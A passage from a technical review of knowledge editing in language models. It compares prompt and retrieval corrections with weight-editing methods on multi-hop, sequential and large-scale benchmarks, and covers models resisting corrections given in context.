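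The filtered score counts only the cases where the correction took hold, so it does not measure how often a person who makes a correction will get consistent answers. Suppose that a prompt correction takes hold in 20 of 100 cases and then carries over to 80% of the consequences, while a weight edit takes hold in 72 cases and carries over to 50%. The prompt has the higher filtered score, but over all 100 cases the weight edit gets 36% of the consequences right and the prompt only 16%. The carry-over rates are invented, but the 20 and the 72 are close to what Cohen and colleagues found on GPT-J.

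The filter also means that the two repairs were scored on different questions, because each was scored only on the edits it made successfully. Those edits may be the easier ones. For LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, the published counts of successful edits are averages over the weight edits, so they don't show how many prompt corrections the filter removed. If it removed many, the prompt's scores of 82.5 and 81.0 overstate how well it works in practice.

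### A matched test in 2026

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compares every method on the same subjects, using 100 RippleEdits edits on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. It is an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher. The models wrote their answers, and the scorer searched the text for the expected name or one of its aliases.

| Repair | GPT-J (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
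|---|---|---|
| Retrieved correction in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| None | 7.4 | 15.2 |

The retrieved correction scored highest on both GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 27 points higher than AlphaEdit, well over twice AlphaEdit's score. AlphaEdit was only 1.6 points above the unedited model, and ROME was slightly below it. With 100 edits, these small differences from the unedited model may be due to chance, but the gap between retrieval and AlphaEdit probably isn't.

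All the scores are far below those from 2023. On relation specificity, Cohen and colleagues' filter keeps only questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, so that model would score 100%. The unedited models in Singh's test scored only 7.4% and 15.2%, which suggests that the test includes many questions they could never answer. Such questions lower every method's score, so the order of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

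INLAY, Singh's own method, did worse than retrieval. It keeps corrections in a table outside the model and, when a correction seems to apply, raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens as the model writes. This works well for repeating "Inter Miami" but does little to produce "Major League Soccer". WISE's results are harder to compare with the others because its edits accumulated during the test, while the other methods made one edit at a time.

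Singh also describes a software error that could affect other comparisons. With one setting, the editing library EasyEdit restores the original weights before it returns the model, so any test run afterward measures the unedited model. This would produce scores close to the unedited ones, much like ROME's on Qwen2.5-7B. After another error invalidated an earlier round of the comparison, Singh checked that every edit in the final round was in place.

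### Longer chains

RippleEdits tests chains of at most two links. MQuAKE, the multi-hop test set by Zhong and colleagues, has questions with two, three or four links, and an edit can change any or all of the facts in the chain. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), Lou Pearlman becomes a citizen of India and India's capital becomes Taloga, so the capital of Pearlman's country should change from Washington to Taloga.

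Weight edits did badly on this test from the start. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly before editing, but gave the new correct answer to only 7.6% after ROME edits. A correction of the data in September 2024 changed these figures to 40.5% and 7.4%.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists scores by the number of links, with a prompt that asks GPT-J to write out the intermediate steps. PMET refines MEMIT, and IFMET is the paper's own method.

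| Repair of GPT-J | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old answers) | 48.9 | 30.7 | 48.9 | 42.8 |
| MEND | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| MEMIT | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| ROME | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 18.1 |
| PMET | 26.7 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| IFMET | 44.1 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 31.0 |

ROME's 18.1% is higher than the original 7.6%, probably because of the written steps. Its score falls sharply from two links to three, and it falls from 23.8% in cases with one edited fact to 2.6% in cases with four.

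In Zhong and colleagues' own tests, MeLLo, which splits the question and looks up a stored correction for each part, did much better than the weight edits. They group its scores by how many cases have their corrections in the same store, not by how many links each chain has, so their results do not show whether its advantage grows with longer chains.

Putting corrections from different test cases in the same store made some of the expected answers wrong. Suppose one case moves Messi to Inter Miami and another moves Inter Miami to the Mexican league. If both corrections are in the store, Major League Soccer is no longer the right answer to the first case's question about Messi's league. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts break the expected answers in 998 of the 3,000 cases that researchers usually test. A system that correctly follows every stored correction loses points on these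 cases. This error doesn't affect the scores in the table because the researchers edited one case at a time. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later corrected the data further.

A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate answer, for example by naming the wrong club and then the right league. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score that gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right. This score works only for methods that write out those answers, so it can't be applied to an edited model that replies with just the name of the league.

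### Why the second link fails

After an edit, a model can answer a direct question about the edited fact correctly and still fail a question that combines it with another fact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an edit changes the capital of Spain to Hartford, and the model gives Hartford when asked for Spain's capital. But when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, it still gives Madrid.

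ROME and its successors write the new object under a key that the model computes at the last token of the subject's name. The Picasso question doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the model never computes that key in the usual place. By the time it works out the country at some other token, the early layers, which hold the edit, have already processed that token.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this order of events in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last token of two-link questions into scores for possible next tokens. The score for the unnamed subject, such as Spain, peaked around layers 15 to 17, and the score for the final answer peaked around layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject directly, the subject's score showed no such peak before the answer's.

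Next, they tested whether the model uses this intermediate result. They altered the hidden state so that it no longer favored the unnamed subject, and measured how much the final answer's probability dropped. Changes at layers 17 to 19 had a clear effect, while suppressing an irrelevant token had almost none. A similar change to the MLP blocks' outputs had its effect in layers 17 to 21. This second experiment is weaker evidence because they measured the answer's probability in the altered block's own output, not the model's final output. Still, both experiments place the recall of the second fact well above layers 3 to 8, where MEMIT and PMET edit GPT-J.

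If this account is right, the edited fact's position in the chain should matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 300 two-link questions for each position. After editing with PMET, GPT-J answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, it had answered 50.6% of the first group and 41.7% of the second correctly with the old facts, so the second group was not simply too hard for it.

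RippleEdits supports the prediction less clearly. On GPT-J, ROME did worse on POPULAR edits when the edited fact came second (21.0%) than when it came first (44.1%). It did better with the edited fact second on RANDOM edits (49.9% against 40.8%) and RECENT edits (50.5% against 29.5%). The two studies differ in their questions, filters and scoring, which may explain some of the conflict. Late recall probably explains many of the failures on MQuAKE, but it can't be the only thing that determines whether an edit carries over.

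A correction in the prompt should depend less on whether the edited fact comes first or second in the chain, because the model can attend to the correction at every layer. Once the model has worked out that Argentina's captain is Messi, a later attention block can find the sentence about Messi and copy his club. LLaMA's score of 80.3% on compositionality II for RANDOM edits fits this explanation, but GPT-NeoX's results fit it less well. With the correction in the prompt, GPT-NeoX scored 90.0% when the edited fact came first but only 55.6% when it came second, so a model may not be able to use a correction halfway through a chain even when it is in the input.

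### Editing the later layers as well

IFMET, which Zhang and colleagues built on their diagnosis, edits the model twice. It first makes an ordinary PMET edit to layers 3 to 8. It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token of a two-link prompt that leads to the subject without naming it. For Spain, the prompt could be "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The method builds these prompts from Wikidata facts that have Spain as their object.

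On the 3,000 MQuAKE cases, this raised accuracy from PMET's 17.0% to 31.0%. As expected from the diagnosis, the gain was largest when the edited facts were at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 11.9% to 35.2%. When they were at the start, it rose from 19.8% to 31.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, on a smaller set of questions.

| Edit to GPT-J | Multi-hop questions | Direct question |
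|---|---|---|
| PMET only | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| PMET, then two-link prompt in later layers (IFMET) | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| PMET, then two-link prompt in early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| PMET, then direct prompt in later layers | 17.7 | 100 |
| Two-link prompt in later layers only | 23.1 | 66.6 |

The most useful result is that the two-link prompts gave no gain when the edit went into early layers. The method takes these prompts from the same kinds of relation as the test, so they could have improved the score just by resembling the test questions. The lack of gain in early layers suggests that the later layers matter. (A later section discusses how strongly such an improvement indicates where a fact is stored.) With the extra edit, the share of neighboring facts that stayed the same fell from 78.6% to 69.9%, and an edit to GPT-J took about twice as long.

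He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, started from the same problem in January 2026. Their experiment shows how much is lost between the single facts and the chain. They edited GPT-J with ROME at layer 5 and asked about each link separately and then about both together, with a prompt that encouraged an immediate answer. When the edit changed the first link, the model gave the edited fact correctly in 92.5% of cases and the other fact in 90.8%. If it could always combine two facts that it knows, and errors on the two links were independent, it would get about

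$$0.925 \times 0.908 \approx 0.84$$

or 84% of the two-link questions right. It got 28.3%. When the edit changed the second link, the same calculation gives 60%, and the model got 3.9%.

Moving the edit to a later layer doesn't solve this. At layer 20, accuracy with an edited second link rose only to 10.0%, and the model often failed to give the new fact when the direct question was reworded. He, Chen and colleagues suggest that in later layers a subject's key depends more on the exact wording, so a reworded question no longer matches the key the edit used.

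Their solution, Redundant Editing, writes the same fact into several layers. It computes a separate ROME edit for each layer and puts all the edited matrices into one model, so that at least one copy should be available whenever the model needs the fact. The table gives accuracy on two-link questions and the share of neighboring facts in CounterFact for which the model still rates the right object as more likely.

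| Layers edited | First link edited | Second link edited | Average | Neighboring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Average accuracy is 15.5 points higher with six layers than with one, a relative gain of 96%. The whole gain comes from questions whose second link was edited, while accuracy on the other questions is five points lower.

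The loss of neighboring facts makes this gain hard to interpret. When an edit changes the second link, the new object is itself the right answer to the two-link question. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that answers "Spain" to any question about a building's location will correctly answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" After six edits, the model preferred the new object on 83% of the prompts about neighboring subjects, for which that object was the wrong answer. Some of the rise from 3.9% to 39.8% may come from repeating the new object indiscriminately. When the edit changes the first link, repeating the new object gives the wrong answer, and the method didn't help on those questions. IFMET's gain is more convincing in this respect because IFMET also improved on questions whose first link was edited and lost far fewer neighboring facts.

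The way the edits combine helps explain the damage. MEMIT divides the gap between the old and new values among its layers, but Redundant Editing computes each edit as if it were the only one, so the combined change is much too strong. He, Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the lost answers to an edited signal that drowns out other information. The model's text also becomes far more repetitive.

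No published result compares either method with a prompt correction on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues argue for weight edits on other grounds, including the longer input that prompt corrections require, the risk that retrieval misses a correction, and security. He, Chen and colleagues compare ROME at different layers. They say in their introduction that ROME outperforms in-context learning, but they cite earlier work for this and report no such test on multi-hop questions.

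### Taking one link at a time

The late second link is a problem only if the model has to work out the whole chain before it writes anything. MeLLo avoids this by having the model write the answer to each link before moving to the next. Once the model has written that Argentina's captain is Messi, the next question can name him, and the model can treat it as a direct question.

Singh built a similar loop for retrieved corrections, but at first it did much worse than a single prompt, correctly answering 5.0% of a sample of MQuAKE questions compared with 22.5%. Every failure Singh examined ended without an answer. The loop searched the store for a correction at each link and stopped if it found none, but most links in these chains have no correction. In 277 of 354 groups of questions, only one fact in a chain of two or three had changed.

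Singh then had the model answer from its own knowledge whenever the search found nothing, and accuracy on the same sample rose to 47.5%. The sample may have had as few as 40 questions, since all three percentages are multiples of 2.5, but Singh reports that the gain also held at a second model size. MeLLo avoids the earlier failure because it keeps the model's own draft answer when no correction contradicts it.

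Comparing such a loop with an edited model that has to answer at once changes both where the correction is made and how the model works through the question. An edited model can also take one link at a time. In He, Chen and colleagues' test, when ROME edited the first link at layer 5, the model gave both links correctly more than 90% of the time if asked about them separately, so a loop could in principle recover most of the missing answers. The closest existing evidence is less encouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-J to write out its steps raised PMET's accuracy only from 11.2% to 17.0%, and IFMET's from 23.0% to 31.0%. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is not good at this kind of reasoning. Newer models are, but the edited reasoning model that reasoned its way from Dagobert to Clovis I had also written out its steps.

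## What happens when corrections accumulate?

A model in use needs more than one correction. Messi changes clubs, a minister resigns, a company moves its headquarters, and each new correction has to work alongside the earlier ones. In sequential editing, researchers apply corrections one after another to the same model and then test all of them. Most weight-editing methods fail this test, some after a few dozen corrections. AlphaEdit can handle many more, and prompt corrections work almost as well when many are stored as when there are few.

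### From one edit to more than a thousand

Ren and colleagues applied zsRE corrections to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured reliability as the edits accumulated, again using a second model to judge written answers. The table gives the percentage of corrected facts that the model stated correctly after each number of edits. The full set has more than 1,000 corrections.

| Repair | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
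|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

ROME had lost nearly all of its corrections by the fiftieth edit. MEMIT held steady for 500 edits but failed completely before the thousandth, so a test that stopped at 500 would have shown almost nothing wrong. After the full set of edits with either method, the model also answered no unrelated questions correctly, down from 14.3% before any edit.

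AlphaEdit finished with a reliability of 69.5% and scored 55.5% on paraphrases. It was weakest on portability, a broader measure related to multi-hop consistency, where it scored 8.6%, compared with 3.7% for the unedited model and 46.4% for SCR's retrieved corrections. Its portability was only about 10% after a single edit, so accumulation did not cause this weakness. As the edits accumulated, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly did fall, by about two fifths, to 8.4%.

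How well AlphaEdit holds up also depends on which facts are edited. On the counterfactual Wikidata edits, the same model finished with a reliability of 30.5%, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30.2% to 1.3%. With SCR, reliability on these edits was 88.2% and accuracy on unrelated questions was 28.4%.

The ranking was the same on zsRE with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. ROME's reliability fell from 36% for single edits to 1% in the sequential test, while AlphaEdit's rose from 43% to 46% and SCR's from 85% to 90%. All these scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used about 100 facts, so gains of a few points could be due to chance.

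Corrections accumulate faster when each update is an event, because one event can change several facts. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to break each event in a test set called ELKEN into triples, which they then edited into the model one by one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 56.7% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, 40.6% after a single event was edited in with AlphaEdit, and 20.0% after all of them were. With SCR, which kept each event as ordinary text, the score fell only from 52.6% after one event to 50.9% after all of them.

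A growing store makes retrieval harder because the retriever has more wrong sentences to choose from. On Llama-2-13B, SCR's reliability fell only from 70.4% to 68.8% when the store held the full zsRE set instead of one correction, but its score on paraphrases fell from 70.1% to 61.0% and its portability from 47.8% to 38.7%. The model itself is undamaged, and a better retriever could recover some of the loss.

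### Mathematical reasoning after 10 and 100 edits

None of the zsRE corrections is about mathematics, so a change in mathematical ability is a sign of damage well beyond the edited facts. Ren and colleagues tested the edited DeepSeek model on five problem sets, including two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The table shows its average accuracy in percent.

| Repair | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
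|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 |

The model lost less than three points after ten ROME edits, but after a hundred it could not solve a single problem. RECT, which limits the size of the weight change, seems to do more damage than ROME after ten edits, but most of its drop comes from one test set. Its listed score on that set is identical to its score on another test, so this 33.02 may be a copying error.

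AlphaEdit is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that changing the weights damages a model's core abilities. With AlphaEdit, the model's mathematics score hardly changed, and its average on three broader tests of science and general knowledge fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. A model can therefore keep its ability to reason after 100 weight edits and still reason badly from the edited facts.

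### A geometric account of the damage

Ren and colleagues propose a reason why small weight changes could do so much harm. They observe that a model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A disturbance too small to matter in a direction with a lot of variation could swamp the signal in a direction with little.

To measure this, they ran $n = 100{,}000$ samples of web text through a model and collected the hidden states of one layer in a matrix. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits such a matrix into perpendicular directions. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of the model's own signal in that direction is

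$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If an edit moves the hidden state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is the size of that movement divided by the typical signal:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

When $R_k$ is above 1, the disturbance is larger than the signal that was there before the edit.

Layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how far apart the directions are. Its largest singular value is 504.9 and its smallest is 0.00012. Take a disturbance of 0.00001 in each of these two directions, a size chosen only for illustration. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so

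$$R_{\text{weak}} = \frac{316 \times 0.00001}{0.00012} \approx 26, \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \frac{316 \times 0.00001}{504.9} \approx 0.000006$$

The same disturbance is 26 times the usual signal in the weak direction and about six millionths of it in the strong one.

In the worst case, every edit shifts the state in the same direction, and the relative change after $T$ edits is about $T$ times the change after one. A hundred such edits would raise this change in the weak direction from 26 to about 2,600. If the shifts were random, they would partly cancel, and the total would grow roughly with the square root of $T$, reaching about 260 after a hundred edits.

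The last step is to explain how a distorted hidden state leads to a wrong answer. Later layers compute with the whole state, so a distortion in one layer can affect every layer after it. But the account does not assume that the weak directions carry anything important. If later layers barely use a direction, a disturbance 26 times as large as its usual signal may do no harm.

### How well the account holds up

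The derivation rests on three assumptions. Hidden states must have such weak directions, a single edit must change the states so little that a linear approximation is good enough, and the directions must not change as edits accumulate.

The measurements broadly support the first assumption. In every measured layer of three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the largest singular value was at least 4 million times the smallest. However, ratios this large are close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so if the calculation used that precision, rounding may affect the smallest values.

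The third assumption fails quickly for ROME. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after editing, using a measure that is 1 when the two sets line up and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.97 after ten ROME edits, 0.27 after twenty and 0.03 after fifty. Reliability at the same points was 73%, 43% and 2%. Strictly, the formula no longer applies once the directions have moved, so it does not describe the collapse itself. Ren and colleagues argue that the shift makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts, which is plausible.

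Another difficulty is that $R_k$ after one edit does not distinguish the methods that last from those that fail. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was above 1 in more than 99.9% of the directions in nearly every layer measured for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For MEND, it was above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions, yet MEND was the first to fail. As edits accumulate, the values rise sharply for ROME and MEMIT but stay more stable for AlphaEdit.

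Some of the measurements may also include effects that do not come from the edits. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed the hidden states by the same average amount, to two decimal places, in each of five layers from 10 to 30, which would be a strange coincidence for three different changes to the weights. Under AlphaEdit, the alignment of the 2,000 strongest directions was 0.003 after the first edit, 0.940 after the second and 0.002 after the fourth, which is hard to reconcile with damage that builds up steadily.

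To relate the geometry to performance, Ren and colleagues correlated $R_k$ with the four editing scores over each editing sequence. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance always fell as $R_k$ rose. For reliability, the correlation was −0.96 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME, both statistically significant. With AlphaEdit it was −0.20, and none of AlphaEdit's four correlations was significant in the main analysis. Ren and colleagues suggest that this might be because AlphaEdit's projection prevents the harmful changes, but AlphaEdit's scores might also have changed too little to correlate with anything.

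Even the strong correlations are weak evidence about what causes the damage, because $R_k$ and the damage both grow with the number of edits. Any other quantity that grows with the number of edits would also correlate with the damage. A more direct test would cancel an edit's effect on the weak directions alone and check whether the model recovers. The evidence supports treating the framework as a falsifiable hypothesis, as Ren and colleagues do, and not as a conclusive theory.

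### Why some weight edits last longer than others

A small sequential test by Singh in 2026 is further evidence against treating all weight edits alike. On GPT-2 XL, ROME had lost every earlier correction and all its locality by the twenty-fifth edit, and it collapsed on GPT-J too. MEMIT kept perfect scores for both retention and locality on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. Singh had attributed compounding damage to weight editing in general in an earlier draft, but narrowed the claim to ROME. However, the paper does not report the number of MEMIT edits, and MEMIT also looked safe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until somewhere between 500 and 1,000 edits.

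Part of the explanation is in the formulas. ROME protects the keys found in sample text, but it has no term for the keys of earlier edits. The earlier two-dimensional example shows what can follow. After the first edit, the matrix gave $(3,1)$ for the key $(1,1)$. Suppose a second edit has to make the key $(1,0)$ give $(1,2)$. The matrix currently gives $(2,0)$ for it, so the gap is $(-1,2)$, and ROME's update is

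$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new key now has the right value, but the first key gives $(2,3)$ instead of $(3,1)$. The second edit has overwritten the first, even though one matrix could have satisfied both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

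A method can find such a matrix only if it accounts for both facts together. MEMIT does this for all the facts in one batch, but its original form has no term for earlier batches. AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits and also removes changes that would act on the keys of preserved facts. This is consistent with AlphaEdit lasting the longest.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, used MEMIT to make the same 10,000 real-world factual updates to Llama-2-7B in batches of different sizes. When they made the updates one at a time, the model collapsed after about 250. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked but later ones ruined the model. A single batch of 10,000 caused no collapse, but the model answered fewer questions about the updated facts correctly than it had before editing.

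This helps reconcile the collapse with MEMIT's original success with 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEMIT also made those edits in one batch, and the test only compared the probabilities of two answers. Few people who maintain a model can wait until they have 10,000 corrections. They could keep a list and rerun the whole batch on the original weights whenever they add a correction, but each rerun would take longer than the last, and they could already put corrections from that list in a prompt.

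MEMIT outlasted ROME even when both made one edit at a time, so batching can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and does not require an exact fit, so it disturbs each matrix less. Singh also attributes the difference to the spread over layers.

### Half a million real changes

Most of the sequential tests use at most a few thousand invented facts. Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from real facts that were new or changed in successive copies of Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight consecutive groups, and its pipeline can add later changes automatically.

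They compared three kinds of repair on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For retrieval, they stored every question with its new answer and put the two most similar pairs before each test question, without a confirmation step like SCR's. For continued fine-tuning, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, with ten passes over each group of changes. For editing, they tested four methods, including ROME, MEMIT and WISE but not AlphaEdit.

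On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, fell to almost zero within the first few hundred changes. WISE, another editing method, matched retrieval for fewer than 500 changes, then declined, and by 10,000 it was no better than the unedited model. The other repairs were run on the whole set of corrections, and the table gives their average accuracy on Llama-3-8B, in percent.

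| Repair | Updated facts | Rephrased | In the style of a persona | Two links | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

Retrieval's 99.2% is an easy score to reach because the test question is identical to one in the store. Rephrased questions and questions written in the style of a persona, such as a pirate or detective, are better tests, and retrieval leads on those too. Its advantage nearly disappears on two-link questions, partly because the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time.

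The scoring seems lenient. The five unedited models answered 41% to 50% of the updated questions correctly by this count, although Thede and colleagues also list 82% of the questions as unsolved. The scores probably include partial credit, so they are not comparable with those of Ren and colleagues. The last column again measures accuracy, not locality. Retrieval may have raised this accuracy because some of the supposedly unrelated facts come from the changed part of Wikidata and could be in the store.

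Fine-tuning had its own trouble with accumulation. Plain LoRA learned well over the first 100,000 changes and then gradually lost ground. On Mistral-7B it averaged only 29.2% on the updated facts, well below the unedited model's 48.8%. Merging made it more stable. After each group of changes, the new weights were a weighted average of the old and the freshly trained ones:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,w_{\text{old}} + 0.25\,w_{\text{trained}}$$

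This slowed the learning of each group but preserved more of what came before. With merging, the Mistral model averaged 61.8%.

These results look inconsistent with those of Ren and colleagues, in which a related method, AdaLoRA, fell from 58.8% reliability on Llama-2-13B to zero in the sequential test. The most likely reason is again batch size. AdaLoRA trained on one fact at a time, so nothing in the training discouraged it from overwriting the previous fact, whereas LoRA trained on tens of thousands of varied facts at a time. Neither method uses a diagnosis to choose where to change the weights, so the success of LoRA with merging shows that changing the weights can work at this scale, but not that choosing where to change them helps.

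### What each repair costs

Ren and colleagues found no method that was fast both at recording corrections and at answering questions. Adding text to a store was the quickest way to record a correction, followed by storing embeddings, storing hidden states and changing the weights. But retrieving a stored correction takes time whenever someone asks a question.

Singh reports that adding a correction to INLAY's table, which mainly involves computing an embedding, took 5 to 15 milliseconds, while weight edits that rely on gradient descent took seconds. Storing all the WikiBigEdit changes at 10 milliseconds each would take about 84 minutes. Making them one by one in the weights would take nearly 12 days at two seconds each, the time ROME needed on GPT-2 XL, even if the model remained usable.

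Once a weight edit is in place, the model answers as fast as before. Retrieval roughly doubled the time for a pass through the model in tests by Thede and colleagues, because of the search and the longer input. Whether this delay matters depends on how many questions the model receives per correction. Suppose each edit takes two seconds and retrieval adds 50 milliseconds to each question. A thousand edits then take 2,000 seconds, the same time that retrieval adds over 40,000 questions. A busy service could receive that many questions in minutes.

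The extra input can be short. The WikiBigEdit questions and answers total 6.9 million tokens, or about 14 per pair, so two retrieved pairs add fewer than 30 tokens. Retrieving 100 pairs would add about 1,400, and Thede and colleagues found that a pass through the model then took three times as long as with one pair. Longer corrections, such as paragraphs about an event, would use up the context faster.

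A store also takes up memory. The embedding model in the WikiBigEdit test produces 768 numbers for each question. At four bytes per number, half a million embeddings need about 1.6 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs at two bytes per parameter. A weight edit doesn't make the finished model larger, but making the edit requires access to the weights and enough memory to run gradient descent. ROME also needs the covariance matrix for the edited layer, which takes about 0.8 gigabytes in Llama-3.1-8B, where a key has 14,336 entries, at four bytes per matrix entry.

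Corrections sometimes have to be changed later. When Messi next changes clubs, someone can replace the sentence in the store. Deleting that sentence restores the original model's answers exactly. Someone who edited the weights can either overwrite the old club with the new one, which adds another edit to the sequence, or return to a saved copy of the weights and lose every correction made since it was saved.

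## When does a correction in the prompt fail?

Prompt corrections have matched or beaten weight edits in most comparisons so far. But a model can still give its stored answer despite the correction, and a system can apply a correction to the wrong question or retrieve text that is incomplete or false. Some goals also require changing the weights, which no prompt can do. Weight edits have trouble in several of these situations too, so a prompt's failure doesn't by itself show that a weight edit would work better.

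### The model keeps its stored answer

To work, a correction in the prompt has to outweigh what the model recalls. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often this happens in five recent models, using 450 questions from PopQA, a question set whose subjects range from obscure to famous. The test put one false sentence before each question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. In a harder version, the model first answered the question without the false sentence. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

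| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Given the correcting sentence alone, four of the five models followed it at least 96% of the time. Models resisted the correction mainly when they had already given an answer, although DeepSeek's scores were low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. A model in use can also answer before it sees the correction, for example when someone asks about Messi's club, the model says Paris Saint-Germain, and the system then fetches the correction. MeLLo also has the model draft an answer before it receives the correction, though its worked examples may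 make the model more likely to change that answer.

How well known the subject is predicts resistance. For Claude, the estimated odds of following the sentence are proportional to $(v+1)^{-0.391}$, where $v$ is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page (taking the study's logarithm as natural). Ten times as many views therefore multiply the odds by

$$10^{-0.391} \approx 0.41$$

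If Claude follows a correction in the prompt 95% of the time for one subject (odds of 19 to 1), it follows one about 89% of the time for a subject with ten times the views (about 7.7 to 1). Models make many of their mistakes on obscure facts, where corrections are most likely to work. A correction is more likely to fail on a famous fact that has since changed, like Messi's club.

An instruction can remove most of this resistance. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they adopted its answer almost every time, for famous and obscure subjects alike. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted the document's answer in only 6% to 12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. The sentences were all false, so some resistance is desirable in a model that reads text from strangers. But a prompt correction comes from someone the model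 should believe, and that person can say so in the prompt.

Corrections fail more often, and less predictably, in smaller open models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 of these models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the models kept the stored answer for 30% of capitals and 58% of official languages, but only 7% of company headquarters. Among these models, the larger ones kept it more often, partly because they had more answers stored. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the tested book authors even without a conflicting statement in the prompt. Seventeen of the 31 models kept the stored answer more often for better-known countries, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not.

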